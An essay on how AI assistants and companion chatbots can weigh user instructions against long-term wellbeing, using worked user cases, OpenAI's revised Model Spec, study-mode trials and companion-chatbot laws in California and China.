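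An assistant has more reason to delay giving an answer when the user has consented to it. A student who has turned on a study mode almost certainly wants to learn, because she has said so, and she minds less when the answer doesn't come at once. If she switches the mode off at eleven at night, the assistant could ask once whether she means to.

The sum has two limits. First, somebody has to decide that losing an interest in hard books counts as 5 rather than 2, which reopens the argument about standards, and a company might give the highest numbers to the losses that would make people cancel their subscriptions. Second, large benefits can't make a deceptive or insulting act acceptable, so the sum is useful only for choosing among acts that already survive the objections above.

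### Five people

| | Chance | Loss a question would avoid | Cost of asking now | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with a deadline | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | No: 0.1 against 3 |
| Ana | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | Once: 1.5 against 1 |
| Bereaved man awake at night | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | Not tonight: 0.6 against 3 |
| Anxious man rehearsing | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes: 2 against 0.5 |
| Contented companion user | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | No: 1 against 4 |

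Suppose a worker has twenty minutes to get the main points out of a sixty-page report, and she asks an assistant for them. Listing the points is both what she asked for and what she'd endorse on reflection. An assistant that made her find them herself by default would be maddening. If she mentioned last month that she wanted to get better at reading such reports, the assistant can offer afterwards to show her how it chose the points.

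The rule is meant for cases like Ana's, but the assistant doesn't need to wait for her answer before writing the summary. It can write the summary, say which chapter contains the main argument, and end by asking whether she'd like help with it. That's probably less trouble than asking first. If she doesn't reply, the assistant can assume for now that she doesn't want the help.

The bereaved man's wife died in the spring, and at three in the morning he wants to talk about her. He very likely needs other people, but none of them are awake, so raising it tonight would achieve almost nothing and might sound like an attempt to get rid of him. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the guidance, gives the example of a user who says he is feeling a little lonely tonight. It recommends a reply that offers to talk and asks what would help most, and rejects one in which the assistant wishes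 it could hold him and tells him how happy he makes it. The recommended approach seems right here too. The assistant can listen, and if he tells it a story about his wife that his daughter would love, it might offer to help him write it down for her. A reflective friend would do much the same. If he says he doesn't want to live, the assistant should stop thinking about substitutes and help him reach somebody immediately.

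The anxious man wants to practise asking his brother to repay a loan. The assistant should agree, and should play the brother as someone who might get annoyed, because practice against a pushover won't prepare him. Then it should ask when he plans to call, which is a small question since the call is why he came. If he comes back for a fourth rehearsal without having called, it would be better to say that he sounded ready last time and ask what's stopping him than to play the brother again without comment. I think refusing the rehearsal would be a mistake, since it could leave him more anxious and no closer to calling.

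The hardest case is a contented user who has talked to the same companion every evening for two years and has told it never to remind her about other people. Her contentment may itself result from erosion, but that is equally true of any settled taste, and without further evidence an assistant should not reopen the question against her instructions. Effort by default doesn't help, because she has already switched it off. The company can still measure how users like her are doing on average without bothering her.

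But she has only asked for no reminders. She hasn't asked the companion to talk her out of seeing her sister. If she mentions that her sister has invited her for the weekend, it shouldn't act hurt or agree too quickly that the journey is a nuisance. It could also have asked her at the outset whether she wanted it to raise the subject once a year or never. If she chose never, it should respect that.

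### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company now organises the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care covers considering the circumstances of people affected by a model's work, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

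*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Model Spec's passages on reliance. Under those passages, when a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to learn a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It shouldn't turn a request for help into a lecture. The model should also encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals, and it shouldn't take the place of human relationships.

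One of OpenAI's examples is nearly the same as Alice's. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding, and then follow the answer.

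The new section on context limits what a model may conclude from a person's history. KIberblick explains that the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a permanent preference, and that it should distinguish what users said from what it inferred. It should bring up old information only when the benefit outweighs risks such as the information being out of date. An inferred preference can never outweigh an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. So if the model suspects from Ana's history that she wants to understand the book, it may mention this, but it should still give her the summary she asked for.

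Memory would let the chatbot notice Ben postponing the climbing club, but it might also make his problem worse. Kirk and colleagues, writing about relationships between people and AI, point out that an assistant that accumulates knowledge of one person can come to seem irreplaceable to that person.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI rejecting two extremes. A model that takes instructions literally or chases immediate approval fails people where they need it most, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI says the model should consider how a person might respond with more information or time, for example when they are about to send an angry email. The model may raise such points, but it may not act as though the person has already made the decision it predicts.

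This position seems about right to me, but the guidance is thinner on difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the answer is in doubt. The lava cake is one such example, because the user had stated the aim explicitly and the later request plainly conflicted with it. But Ana has never said why she is reading the book, and Jane has just stopped mentioning music. The rule about skills also depends on the user having said they want to learn.

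The rule about human contact has a similar gap, because the model is supposed to encourage contact within the user's own goals. If months of pleasant evenings have changed Ben's goals, the encouragement stops just when, if the worry is right, he needs it. In OpenAI's 2025 version, the assistant could not enter a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", whatever the user wanted, and no user or developer could override this. That rule forbade almost exactly what premise 2 describes. But a model can't tell from a conversation whether it is breaking the rule, so OpenAI's examples covered things a model can control, such as claiming a special bond with the user or agreeing that friends never understand.

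A further problem is commercial. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the company decides which time is beneficial. It also gives wide latitude to businesses that build on its models. In the 2025 version, OpenAI trusted that developers who restricted their users too much would lose out to competitors. That may well happen to an app that nags, but there is much less reason to expect it to happen to one that people enjoy too much.

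OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

### Reminders, prompts and study modes

None of the long chatbot trials described earlier randomly assigned some people to get a reminder to see their friends and others to get none, so the trials can't show whether such a reminder would have led anyone to see their friends.

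Companies measure what their models write. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that was meant to help the model recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI says the update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. That's a large improvement in the replies, but a reply telling Ben to ring a friend would count as a success even if he didn't ring.

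Study modes have better evidence, since the trials in Türkiye and Sierra Leone gave encouraging results. But in both trials, researchers or teachers decided which tool pupils used. A student at home has to choose the harder mode and stick with it when the ordinary one is a click away.

Many people probably wouldn't use a study mode. Most people in the larger fractions experiment mainly asked the assistant for answers, and most people who got a summary with links to its sources clicked on none of them. If people treated a study mode the same way, most would ignore it. That is no reason to leave it out, since it doesn't inconvenience the people who ignore it, but a company can't resolve the worry just by adding one.

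A company could easily run a proper trial by randomly assigning willing users to get no suggestions, one suggestion tied to something they had mentioned, or a general reminder every day. After three months, it would ask users how often they had seen other people in person and count how many had switched the suggestions off. It should report the results separately for people with nobody to see, in case the reminders make them feel worse. I expect the single suggestion to do better than the daily reminder, if only because people stop reading messages that never change.

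### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. As signed, it covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it excludes others, such as customer service bots. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

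Limiting the reminders to minors partly answers the objection about paternalism, because adults routinely make decisions for children that they couldn't make for each other. OpenAI takes a similar approach in *updating model spec with teen protections*. Its commitments for users under 18 include encouraging offline relationships and neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults.

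However, a timer is a poor way to find people like Ben. He talks to his chatbot for an hour and goes to bed, so he would never see a three-hour reminder, even if he were fifteen. In the British trial, five to ten minutes a day with a warm chatbot was enough to make people more inclined to seek AI companionship later. The reminder better suits someone who has lost track of time. Ben also wouldn't learn anything from it, since he never thought the chatbot was human.

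China's internet regulator tried a more direct approach in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave a companionship service.

The ban on design goals rightly restrains the company, which chose how the chatbot behaves, while leaving Ben free to spend his evenings as he likes and the widower free to keep his companion. But a company can replace people's social lives without meaning to, and one that did mean to would be unlikely to put that in writing. Its lawyers would say that the goal was to relieve loneliness. A regulator would have to infer the goal from what the company measured and rewarded. For instance, it could check whether the company kept a change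 that lengthened conversations after learning that users were seeing less of their friends.

That inference is possible only if someone has collected the second figure. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not whether users see more or less of other people. A rule requiring large companion services to run randomised comparisons of their own designs and publish the effect on users' time with others would give regulators evidence for judging those services. It would also mean the assistant didn't have to work out in each conversation whether Ben should be somewhere else.
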